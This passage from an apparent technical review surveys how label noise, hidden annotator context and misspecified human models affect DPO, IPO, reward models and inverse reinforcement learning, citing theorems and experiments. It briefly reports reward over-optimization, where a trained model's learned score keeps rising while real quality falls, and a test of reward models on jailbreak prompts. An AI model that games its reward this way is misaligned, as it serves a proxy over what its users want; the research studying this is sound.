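Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this is a particular problem for DPO. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log of the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's. The DPO loss on the pair is −log σ(βh). If the pair has only one label, there is no opposing label to offset it, so the loss keeps falling as h grows and approaches its minimum only as the loser's probability goes to zero. This is true for every positive β, so the penalty that should keep the model close to its starting point does not affect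 where the optimum lies.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that if every answer has its own adjustable parameter, a model can minimize the DPO loss by never producing a recorded loser and giving each winner any probability above zero, however small. The model could give nearly all of the remaining probability to answers that no annotator has seen.

Correcting for random flips makes this case worse. On a single record, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' loss falls without limit as the gap h grows, because L goes to zero while L′, which enters with a minus sign, goes to infinity. Their correction works by averaging over many records, but a pair with one label has only one. An older method, label smoothing, minimizes (1 − ε)L + εL′. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject it because it biases the scores even when the flip rate is known. But its loss is smallest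 at a finite gap, where the predicted probability of the recorded winner is 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, that gap is 2.2.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose another remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

(h − 1/(2β))²

Training now aims for a fixed, finite value of h. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's grows to about 148 times its starting value. With β = 1 it grows to 1.6 times. If a share s of the labels favours A, the target for A's advantage is (2s − 1)/(2β), which is proportional to A's lead in the vote. Random flips therefore shrink every target by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, and preserve the order IPO would learn from clean labels. That order may differ from the Bradley-Terry order. In the earlier example with four answers, IPO ranks B above A even without flips.

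Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared DPO and IPO on a toy problem with three outputs and one label for each pair, where the first output beat both others and the second beat the third. DPO converged on always producing the first output at every penalty strength they tried. IPO stayed close to the starting model when the penalty was strong.

They argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less exposed to this problem. In principle the reward model's scores should also become infinite, but regularization during training keeps the model from fitting its data perfectly. The scores therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still take effect.

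Pairs with only one label are common, as in Ziegler and colleagues' data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues add that outputs with no recorded win are common in real data, because possible outputs vastly outnumber comparisons. Although these conditions are common, the extreme result should be much rarer. Engineers usually stop training early, and a language model cannot adjust each answer's probability separately, so correct labels on similar pairs limit the effect of a wrong label on one pair. The danger should be greatest when a large model makes many passes over a small dataset.

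### People who differ for unrecorded reasons

Annotators may disagree because of information missing from the reward model's input, such as their income or the instructions they were following. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such information hidden context. In one example, a chatbot advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students.

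Suppose 80% of the users who give feedback have high incomes, and the chatbot can talk about essays, deadlines or the grant. Each user compares every pair of answers and always chooses the one more useful to them.

| Answer | Usefulness to high-income users (80%) | Usefulness to low-income users (20%) | Average usefulness | Average win rate | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | 2 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 2.6 |
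| Deadlines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 0.7 |
| Grant | 0 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 0 |

The grant answer is the most useful on average, but it gets the lowest score because it beats each of the others only 20% of the time. The comparisons don't record how much it matters to the people who choose it.

The learned scores follow the win rates because of how the Bradley-Terry loss works. Training raises an answer's score when the answer wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it when the answer wins less often. It settles when, for every answer a,

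sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of P(a chosen over b)

The left side is larger for answers with higher scores, so the scores must rank answers in the same order as their average win rates. This average is called the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives each candidate points for every rival ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the result assuming unlimited data, equally frequent pairs, and a score function that can take any form. Under those conditions, random flips leave the whole ranking unchanged because they turn each win rate w into (1 − 2ε)w + ε.

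A Borda count can also go against the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%, so B scores higher even though most people prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would have come first. Different assumptions about the data lead to different rules, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a later proof that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison.

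Sometimes no set of scores fits the comparisons. Dong and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. This happens if three groups of equal size rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. To match these probabilities, each winner's score would have to be log 2 higher than the loser's, but the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair. Dong and colleagues also show that a reward model with richer features can have more of these conflicts, because it can distinguish answers that a cruder model would treat as identical.

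Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, despite hidden differences between people, the learned order of answers matches the order of average usefulness if people's departures from the average opinion are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The learned order can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others. In one of their simulations, options are numbered from 0 to 1, and each option's average usefulness equals its number. Everyone agrees about the options below 0.8, but an option above 0.8 is worth twice its number half the time and nothing the other half. The average win rate drops from about 90% just below 0.8 to about 45% just above it, and the learned scores drop with it.

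Average usefulness may not always be the better goal. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that giving full weight to extreme preferences could be dangerous. But comparisons alone don't let a designer choose how much weight to give them. If low-income users valued the grant answer at 3 instead of 20, it would be the least useful on average, but every recorded choice would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no algorithm can work out how answers rank in average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ratings of how strongly annotators prefer an answer could supply part of the missing information, if teams kept them for training.

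Almost every dataset that combines many people's choices has some hidden context. In HH-RLHF, for example, annotators judged about half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both.

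The order should reverse less often than people disagree. Much of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found was over matters such as length, which both sides probably care about equally. A reversal like the one in the Pell Grant example requires a minority with much more at stake than the majority, as might happen with medical, legal or financial questions. We can't work out how often such reversals happen from the theorem, or from ordinary preference data, because that data does not record the stakes.

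### What the guarantees assume

Several recent papers prove that preference optimization can tolerate noisy labels, but their assumptions exclude much of the noise described above. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume that labels flip at random, that everyone's underlying choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single set of scores, and that the learner knows the flip rate, though in practice they tune it by trying several values. They also assume a log-linear model, which for a language model means training only the last layer, and a starting model whose answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every parameter.

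In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse DPO, IPO and a related method after a limited number of training steps, without assuming that training reaches its optimum. This avoids the infinite gaps that DPO approaches on pairs with one label. Their theorem concerns two kinds of prompts, which the language model represents internally as two clusters of points. The model always chooses between the same two one-word answers, and the right answer depends on the cluster. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error rate on new prompts stays close to zero until the flip rate ε comes near 50%. If they are loose, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), where γ measures how tight the clusters are.

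The theorem also covers annotators who make more mistakes on close pairs. Im and Li expect it to hold when flip rates vary from record to record, with the average rate in place of ε, but they expect weaker results if someone chooses which labels to corrupt. In their experiments on datasets of statements about an AI's goals and attitudes, accuracy held up longer when the two kinds of prompt were better separated, as the theory predicts. Open-ended answers to a medical question may not fall into two neat clusters.

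Other work changes the assumptions about noise or about the true preferences. *Provably Robust DPO* and its successors mostly treat noise as random. A 2025 analysis by Zhou and colleagues, cited in *LatentCP-DPO* (2026), allows an adversary to corrupt labels but assumes a linear model. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) covers corrupted labels and privacy protection, for fixed datasets and for systems that collect new comparisons as they learn. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the theory from pairs to ranked lists. Its guarantee for existing data assumes fixed lists and a log-linear model, and bounds how much computation training needs to get close to the optimum of a cautious objective.

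*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes that labels are flipped at a rate below one half and that the true preference probability is exactly 1. The second assumption means that every pair has a right answer and any disagreement with it is an error. If the right answer were the one that refers the user to a pharmacist, the choice of a user who sincerely finds that referral useless would count as noise.

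*PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that methods based on flips also tend to overlook pairs that have no right answer. If people are evenly split between two greetings, p and q are both 0.5 at every flip rate. Neither possible label is wrong, but training with DPO on a single label still pushes the probability of one greeting toward zero.

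## Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour

Noisy rationality, the usual model of human behaviour in inverse reinforcement learning, describes no real person exactly. Hong and colleagues argue that a small error in the model will usually cause only a small error in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, argue that even a very slight error in the model can cause a large one. Both sides have proved theorems, which are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the learner already knows.

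### How a tiny error can reverse the goal

Hong and colleagues represent the unknown goal as one or more numbers, θ. The learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its model of the person. They measure the error in the goal as the squared straight-line distance between the inferred θ and the true one, and the error in the model as the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and those the model predicts.

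Their negative result covers any task with continuous actions, such as how far to push a joystick. For any model, any dataset and any positive number ε, however small, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by less than ε in every situation and for every goal, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one. Yet the squared error in the goal inferred for this demonstrator is more than half the largest possible.

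In the simplest example, a person picks one number a between 0 and 1 and receives the reward a^θ · (1 − a)^(1 − θ). Someone with θ near 0 wants low numbers, and someone with θ near 1 wants high ones. The learner assumes the person is noisily rational, which is correct unless their θ is below 0.001. In that case, they are about a billion times more likely than the assumption predicts to pick a number inside one extremely narrow interval. Suppose the interval surrounds 0.99 and the person picks 0.99. The learner infers a θ near 1 because the number is high. Someone who knew about the exception would infer a θ near 0, because only people with that goal are so strongly drawn to 0.99.

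The model is still almost right, because the interval is so narrow. If its width is 10⁻¹², a person with θ near 0 chooses an action in it about six times in 10,000. The number 0.99 counts as their most likely action only because probability density is highest there. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the result unlikely to matter in practice. It occurs only if the quirk coincides with the recorded actions and almost identical actions are far less likely.

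### When a nearly right model is enough

Their positive result bounds the average error in the goal. With θ̃ for the inferred goal, θ* for the true one, π̃ for the model and π* for the person's real behaviour,

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The average on the left is over datasets, and the one on the right is over the situations the person visits. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. The curve can therefore have only one peak. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla. Raising the reward for chocolate should never make that person switch to vanilla.

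With plentiful data, no model can fit a person's behaviour better than the person's own action probabilities do, so the true θ fits worse than the best-fitting θ by at most the KL divergence. Because the curve bends at a rate of at least c, a true θ at distance d from the best-fitting θ fits worse by at least cd²/2. Therefore d² is at most 2/c times the divergence, which gives the bound. Halving the divergence halves the bound on d² and reduces the bound on the error d by about 30%.

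The condition can fail in very simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a person in the middle of a three-by-three grid, for whom going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing the person go up is therefore evidence for both low and high values of θ, and a small error in the model can determine which end of the range looks more likely.

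Two further results bound the divergence itself when the model is wrong about the person's beliefs or patience. Patience is usually expressed as a discount rate γ, which means that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. If the true rate is γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, then

KL ≤ 2 · (number of actions) · (largest reward) · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

The bound shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, while even a model that treated all five actions as equally likely would have a divergence of at most 1.6. The practical case for optimism therefore depends on experiments.

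### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues first simulated demonstrators on three small grids containing walls, lava, a distant goal and a nearer waypoint. The waypoint was worth 1 and the goal was worth 3, but the learner had to infer the goal's value, given only that it lay between 1 and 4. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. One kind of demonstrator underestimated this chance and took dangerous routes to the goal. The other was short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. The learner modelled both as noisily rational with correct beliefs. As the researchers made each bias stronger, the error in the inferred value grew at most linearly with the KL divergence.

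The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

For a test with real behaviour, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one policy to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human behaviour. They then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-perfect play with this policy. The more human behaviour a model contained, the more accurately the learner located the pad, and small errors in the model never led to a terrible inference.

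This is encouraging, but the test was easy. Mixing the right answer into a model improves it in every respect at once, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave another in place. The unknown goal was also a single number in every experiment, so the learner could misplace the pad but could not infer a strange reward to explain a crash.

### Measuring the distance between two goals

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the straight-line distance between reward functions. A reward function that gives 1 point for inserting a peg is far from one that gives 100, but both rank all behaviour the same way. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for inserting the peg are very close together, yet a robot that maximizes one will do the opposite of a robot that maximizes the other.

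A STARC metric measures how much two reward functions differ. It first removes differences that cannot affect which behaviour is better. For example, giving a reward earlier makes no difference if a later deduction cancels it after discounting. Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action makes no difference if the action's average reward stays the same. The metric then scales both reward functions to the same size and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The result is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward function that treats all behaviour as equally good is at a distance of 0.5 from any that does not.

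A small STARC distance guarantees that optimizing the wrong reward does limited harm even in the worst case, and a large one means serious harm is possible. The guarantee applies to one environment and one discount rate. Hong and colleagues measured the distance between parameters instead, partly because no such guarantee can cover every environment in which someone might later use the reward. They acknowledged that better measures exist.

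### Misjudging how random a person is

Misjudging how reliable a demonstrator is is a common mistake, but an almost harmless one in the model that Skalse and Abate (2023) studied in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their demonstrators choose each action with probability proportional to exp(αQ), where α is the person's reliability, as before, and Q is the total discounted reward from taking that action and acting perfectly afterwards. If a learner assumes half the true α, it can explain the same behaviour by doubling every reward, which doesn't change the ranking of the possible policies.

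The scale can still matter later, because if engineers train a system with a KL penalty, doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β. The result also assumes that α is the same in every situation. If a demonstrator is careful near the hole but careless on the way there, the learner could get parts of the ranking wrong.

Skalse and Abate prove that a learner assuming noisy rationality will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies under a much weaker condition. In every situation, the person need only take the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. Someone who makes the right movement 40% of the time and each of two wrong ones 30% of the time meets this condition. The proof assumes unlimited data, and the condition fails if most people make the same mistake. A learner that assumes perfect behaviour does not tolerate error to a comparable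 degree.

### Slightly wrong discount rates

A wrong discount rate is more dangerous. Skalse and Abate proved that it removes any guarantee of recovering exactly the right optimal policies. They expected a nearly right rate to give a nearly right reward, but their 2024 paper shows that if the learner's rate differs at all from the person's, no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance is possible. This holds for noisy rationality and almost any other model with ordinary discounting, as long as the person's actions affect what happens next.

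The paper's appendix explains the reason with a three-state example. A person can go straight from the start to the finish or stop at a checkpoint on the way. Suppose that the person's discount rate is 0.95, the learner assumes 0.96, and the person usually goes straight. One reward function that explains this behaviour gives 1 point for the direct route and none for the detour. Another also gives 192 points for reaching the checkpoint and takes away 200 for leaving it. At a discount rate of 0.96 the two changes cancel, since 192 − 0.96 × 200 = 0, so both reward functions fit the behaviour equally well. At the person's real rate, the detour is worth 192 − 0.95 × 200 = 2 points, more than the direct route. If the learner infers the second reward function, a robot that uses it to plan with the correct discount rate will take the detour.

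The example needs rewards of about 200 to overturn a preference worth 1. If the discount rates differed by only 0.001, it would need rewards of more than 1,000. A learner that favours small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose such an explanation, and capping the size of rewards would limit the damage from a small mistake. The theorem has no such cap because it covers every possible reward function.

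### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

The same problem arises when the learner is slightly wrong about what the person thinks their actions will do. Skalse and Abate illustrate it with a slippery grid, where someone who tries to go right is equally likely to move right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Consider two reward functions:

| Movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
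| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

Under both functions, trying to go right on the slippery grid earns 1 on average, because (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1 on average, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so no amount of behaviour on this grid can distinguish the two functions. On a dry grid, where people move exactly as they intend, one function rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

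Inferred goals may also fail to transfer to new environments, which weakens the case for inferring goals instead of copying actions. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a learner with a perfectly correct model of the person has no guarantee that the reward it infers will work in an environment with different dynamics. Even if the dynamics change only slightly, the STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards can be as large as 1, the maximum. Extra knowledge can help rule out some of the wrong rewards. For example, an engineer who knows that only the peg's final position matters can exclude rewards that depend on the direction of each movement.

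### Small disturbances in observed behaviour

Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of behaviour, including noisy rationality, is safe against every small disturbance. Suppose one person slightly prefers the left side of a hole and chooses it 50.1% of the time, while another slightly prefers the right and chooses the left 49.9% of the time. Their goals are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but their behaviour is almost identical. Even a tiny disturbance can reverse a preference that is weak enough.

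People with such weak preferences are probably not the ones a designer worries about most. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the proof in their longer article concerns rewards very close to zero, and that such rewards may be unlikely. Their earlier version of the theorem holds even if every reward function must have a minimum size. But a large reward function can still leave the person nearly indifferent if its positive and negative rewards cancel out, as in the checkpoint example.

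The theorem matters less when people's behaviour clearly reveals their preferences. Suppose a task has a finite number of situations and actions, and a noisily rational person is neither nearly indifferent nor nearly perfect. Substantially different goals then produce measurably different behaviour, so a small enough disturbance cannot cause a large error. Nearly perfect demonstrators are a problem because they almost never take inferior actions, so the data contain little information about how they rank those actions. The Bradley-Terry model is similarly sensitive to near-certain preferences.

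### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred goal by a multiple of the error in the discount rate, while Skalse and Abate prove that no useful bound exists. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues' theorem requires the log-probability curve to bend at some positive rate c in every direction. If the learner considers every possible reward function, it can add rewards and penalties that cancel without changing the predicted behaviour. The curve is then flat in some directions, so the theorem doesn't apply.

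Their assumption that one θ fits the data best also excludes these cases. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption is false for most real problems and that Hong and colleagues never establish when strong log-concavity should hold. These are fair criticisms of a general claim about human goals, but they matter less for an engineer who already knows the form of the reward and needs only one or two numbers, such as how much a customer minds scratches compared with delay.

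The two sides also use "guarantee" differently. Hong and colleagues bound an average over datasets, whereas Skalse and Abate count a model as unsafe if even one pair of reward functions causes trouble, however implausible the pair. They acknowledge this in an appendix and suggest a less demanding test. If the true reward probably belongs to some set of plausible rewards, and the learner chooses from that set whenever it can, the guarantee only has to hold within the set. The set must exclude the strange cases but still include what the person really wants.

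Skalse and Abate give an extreme example in which the restriction works. If only one transition in the environment carries a reward, a wrong discount rate doesn't make the inference unreliable, because the rate doesn't affect which policies are best. Few human goals are that simple, and nobody has shown that training a reward model with billions of parameters reliably avoids the bad explanations. The negative theorems are therefore a reason to test the inferred reward in new conditions before relying on it.

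### Getting the type of mistake right

The theorems concern small errors in the model, but treating a strongly biased person as noisily rational can be a large error. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known goals and several kinds of bias, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. Their main experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the true reward function.

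When the learner wrongly assumed noisy rationality, it could reach worse conclusions than if it had ignored the demonstrations and kept its initial beliefs. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. The learner assumes that the person considered both and infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

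A rough model of the bias often recovered much of this loss. Chan and colleagues found that in many cases a learner given the type of bias, but not its strength, did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Getting the type approximately right also helped. When simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, a learner that assumed they discounted the future steeply still made better inferences than one that assumed noisy rationality. This does not conflict with the theorem about discount rates, because the learner had only 64 reward functions to choose from.

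Biased behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences. A driver who planned three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The average log loss, which is lower when the learner assigns more probability to the true reward function, was 1.383 for the far-sighted driver and 0.690 for the short-sighted one. Assigning equal probability to all four reward functions gives 1.386, so the far-sighted driver's behaviour revealed almost nothing about their reward function.

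Chan and colleagues simulated all of the people in these experiments because nobody can observe a real person's true reward function or assign that person a single bias. Real people have several biases at once, so identifying the right type will be harder than in simulation.

### Options the person did not have

A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, without noticing a cheaper, larger packet on the same shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

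Freedman and colleagues simulated this kind of mistake on four grids with lava, using 24 cases for each of five types of mismatch. In each case, they compared a robot that knew the person's real options with one that assumed the wrong set. For three of the types, the table shows how much reward the second robot lost compared with the first. A negative number means the mistake happened to help.

| Mismatch between the real and assumed options | Average loss | Largest loss |
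|---|---|---|
| Each set has options the other lacks, and both include the best one | −0.001 | 1.2 |
| The robot assumes extra options, including the best one | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Each set has options the other lacks, and only the robot's includes the best one | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero for all five types, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the largest of which accounts for about half of it. In the worst cases, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the least bad one. If all the other routes the robot thinks were available are better, the person seems to have chosen the worst one on purpose. The robot then infers that the person likes lava and long journeys, when they actually dislike both.

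Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the square marked "goal", because people tend to see a goal as the end of a task. The robot treated that square as just one feature of the grid, and assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. Because the person had not considered that route, they demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot's loss was 0.67, where reaching the goal was worth 2.

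Some mismatches between the person's real set of options and the set the robot assumes are neutral on average. If the person would choose the same option from either set, and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped, the expected loss is exactly zero, because every harmful case is matched by one that helps by the same amount. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so symmetrical, since a designer can more easily overlook a person's limitations than imagine limitations that don't exist. Freedman and colleagues still suggest assuming a large set of options, because the worst reversals happen when the robot's set leaves out the other bad options the person faced.

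### Learning how people make mistakes

Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner cannot reliably avoid these assumptions by inferring the person's goal and biases together if it has only a single set of observations and a general preference for simple explanations. For example, a demonstrator who scrapes the rim of the hole may be clumsy and trying to avoid it, or skilful and scraping it on purpose. The recording fits both explanations, so the learner needs information from elsewhere.

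One way to learn how people's behaviour relates to their goals is to observe them on tasks whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) warns that inferring rewards can be highly brittle when the model of the person is wrong, citing Hong and colleagues and Skalse and Abate. It proposes training a system on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour. If people scrape the rim even when they are known to be trying not to, the system can learn that scraping is weak evidence of a wish to scrape. This should work best when people make similar mistakes on tasks with known and unknown goals.

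People's mistakes also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on uncertain or biased demonstrators assumed that their way of acting stayed fixed. Hong and colleagues' partly trained Lunar Lander players, for example, did not improve during their demonstrations. The 2026 paper instead infers rewards from someone who is still learning, without assuming that the person is noisily optimal or always takes the action that looks best so far. If a person scrapes the rim in early attempts to insert a peg but not in later ones, the change is evidence that the scraping was a mistake.

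## Experiments that corrupt preference labels

Researchers who corrupt labels on purpose choose the flip rate, so they know it exactly. In most of these experiments, random flips do modest damage until about a third of the labels are wrong. Random flips harm a system optimized against the reward model more than one would expect from the reward model's accuracy. Errors that depend on what the annotator is judging can do much less or much more damage than random ones.

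### How much random noise costs

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, replaced human annotators with a gold reward model of 11 billion parameters, trained on real human comparisons. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful assistant. For each prompt, they generated eight outputs from a language model with 770 million parameters and grouped them at random into four pairs. The gold model's scores determined the correct winner of each pair. They then corrupted some of the labels, trained the language model on the pairs with DPO, and measured how often the trained model's output scored higher than the starting model's on the gold model, with a win rate of 50% meaning no improvement.

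One study tested random flips and two other kinds of noise at rates from 5% to 50%. Under stochastic noise, A is preferred to B with probability σ((r(A) − r(B))/γ), where r is the score. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a setting γ, and a larger γ makes the judge less reliable. Gaussian noise adds a normally distributed error to each score before the two are compared, to imitate an AI judge that has learned people's preferences imperfectly. Both of these mostly mislabel pairs with similar scores. At the same rate, all three kinds of noise did about the same harm.

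In the paper's experiments, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%. Losses of 20 to 30 points occurred only above 40% noise, and training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong. The abstract states that ten more points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, and later work, such as *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), repeats that figure without the noise range in which it occurred.

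The highest noise rate Gao and colleagues tested was 50%, so the often-cited ten-point increase is the one from 40% to 50%. At 50% the labels are random and contain no information, so no method could have kept the gains it made at 40%. The trained model did worse there than the starting one. The steeper decline near 50% also matches the earlier calculation of how many comparisons are needed to offset flipped labels.

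### What happens to the reward model's accuracy

In the same year, Shen and colleagues reported that reward models' performance drops little until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. They used four public datasets and four starting models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept when they flipped 30% of the training labels.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
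|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

These percentages understate the damage, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model reaches 70% accuracy with clean labels, keeping 95% of that accuracy leaves it at about 67%, which preserves most of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 79% leaves it at about 55%, a loss of about three quarters of that advantage.

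The plain 7-billion-parameter model kept the smallest share on three of the four datasets. A larger model may memorise more of the wrong labels, but size cannot fully explain this result, because the chat version, which is the same size, did better on three of the four. On HH-RLHF, the chat version had an advantage because its makers had already trained it on part of that dataset.

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) later repeated the test with a newer model of 3 billion parameters. With HH-RLHF labels, accuracy on similar pairs fell from 68% to 66% at a 20% flip rate and to 60% at 40%. With Skywork-Reward labels, accuracy on the public test RewardBench fell from 84% to 69% and 61% at the same flip rates. Shen and colleagues had suggested that better datasets tolerate more noise, but in this test accuracy fell most with the dataset that had produced the most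 accurate reward model.

Shen and colleagues also found that as the flip rate rose, the predicted probability that the better answer wins moved toward 50%, usually without crossing it. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this shrinkage. The shrinkage also brought the predicted probabilities closer to the actual frequencies of winning. On UltraFeedback, the average difference between the two fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when 30% of the labels were flipped, so the reward model trained on the original labels must have been overconfident.

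### Why accuracy understates the harm

Once the headline is corrected, the two 2024 studies largely agree about where the steep losses begin. They still measure different things, because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, which optimization uses. If flips only shrank every gap by the same factor, a smaller β would undo the effect. But errors from limited data do not shrink with the gaps, so they become relatively larger.

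In a simple model, flipping preference labels reduces the gain from optimization more than it reduces accuracy. Suppose the true quality of the possible answers to a prompt follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned score is the true quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Flipping 30% of the labels (ε = 0.3) multiplies narrow gaps by 1 − 2ε, or 0.4, and leaves the size of the error about the same. The correlation between score and quality falls from 0.89 to 0.62, and accuracy on random pairs falls from 85% to 71%, a relative drop of 16%. If the system writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average quality of that answer falls from 2.24 standard deviations above the mean to 1.57, a relative drop of 30%.

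In this model, choosing from more answers never does harm, because the errors are no larger for strange answers than for ordinary ones. With real reward models, stronger optimization often improves quality at first and then reduces it, while the learned score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that it occurs even without label noise, in experiments where a gold model supplied error-free labels. Two other studies from that year give evidence that noise makes it worse.

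### Optimizing against a noisy reward model

*AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared three sources of labels for the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter language model: 16 crowdworkers, a pool of 13 simulated annotators, and GPT-4 with a single prompt and no randomness. The researchers built the simulated annotators from three OpenAI models with various prompts and flipped their choices 25% of the time. For each source, they trained a reward model, optimized against it with increasing strength, and had the same kind of annotator judge the results, leaving out the random flips.

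The outputs got better and then worse with the crowdworkers and the varied pool, but only got better with the single GPT-4 judge. That judge matched the majority of three people about as often as another person did, but it was much more consistent. A single annotation differed from the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for crowdworkers, 43% for the varied pool with flips, and 10% for GPT-4.

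The comparison does not isolate noise, because each source also judged its own results. A reward model can closely copy one consistent judge and then score well with that judge. The crowdworkers' over-optimization could also come partly from biases they share. A smaller test in the appendix isolates noise better because it varied the design of the simulated pool. Over-optimization was strongest with both 13 annotators and random flips, and it also seemed to occur with random flips alone.

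Anyone who relied on the single GPT-4 judge to pick a training method would have picked the worse one. That judge rated keeping the best of 1,024 outputs much higher than reinforcement learning. When people supplied the preference labels and judged the outputs, reinforcement learning did better, beating a reference model 55% of the time, compared with 51% for keeping the best of 1,024.

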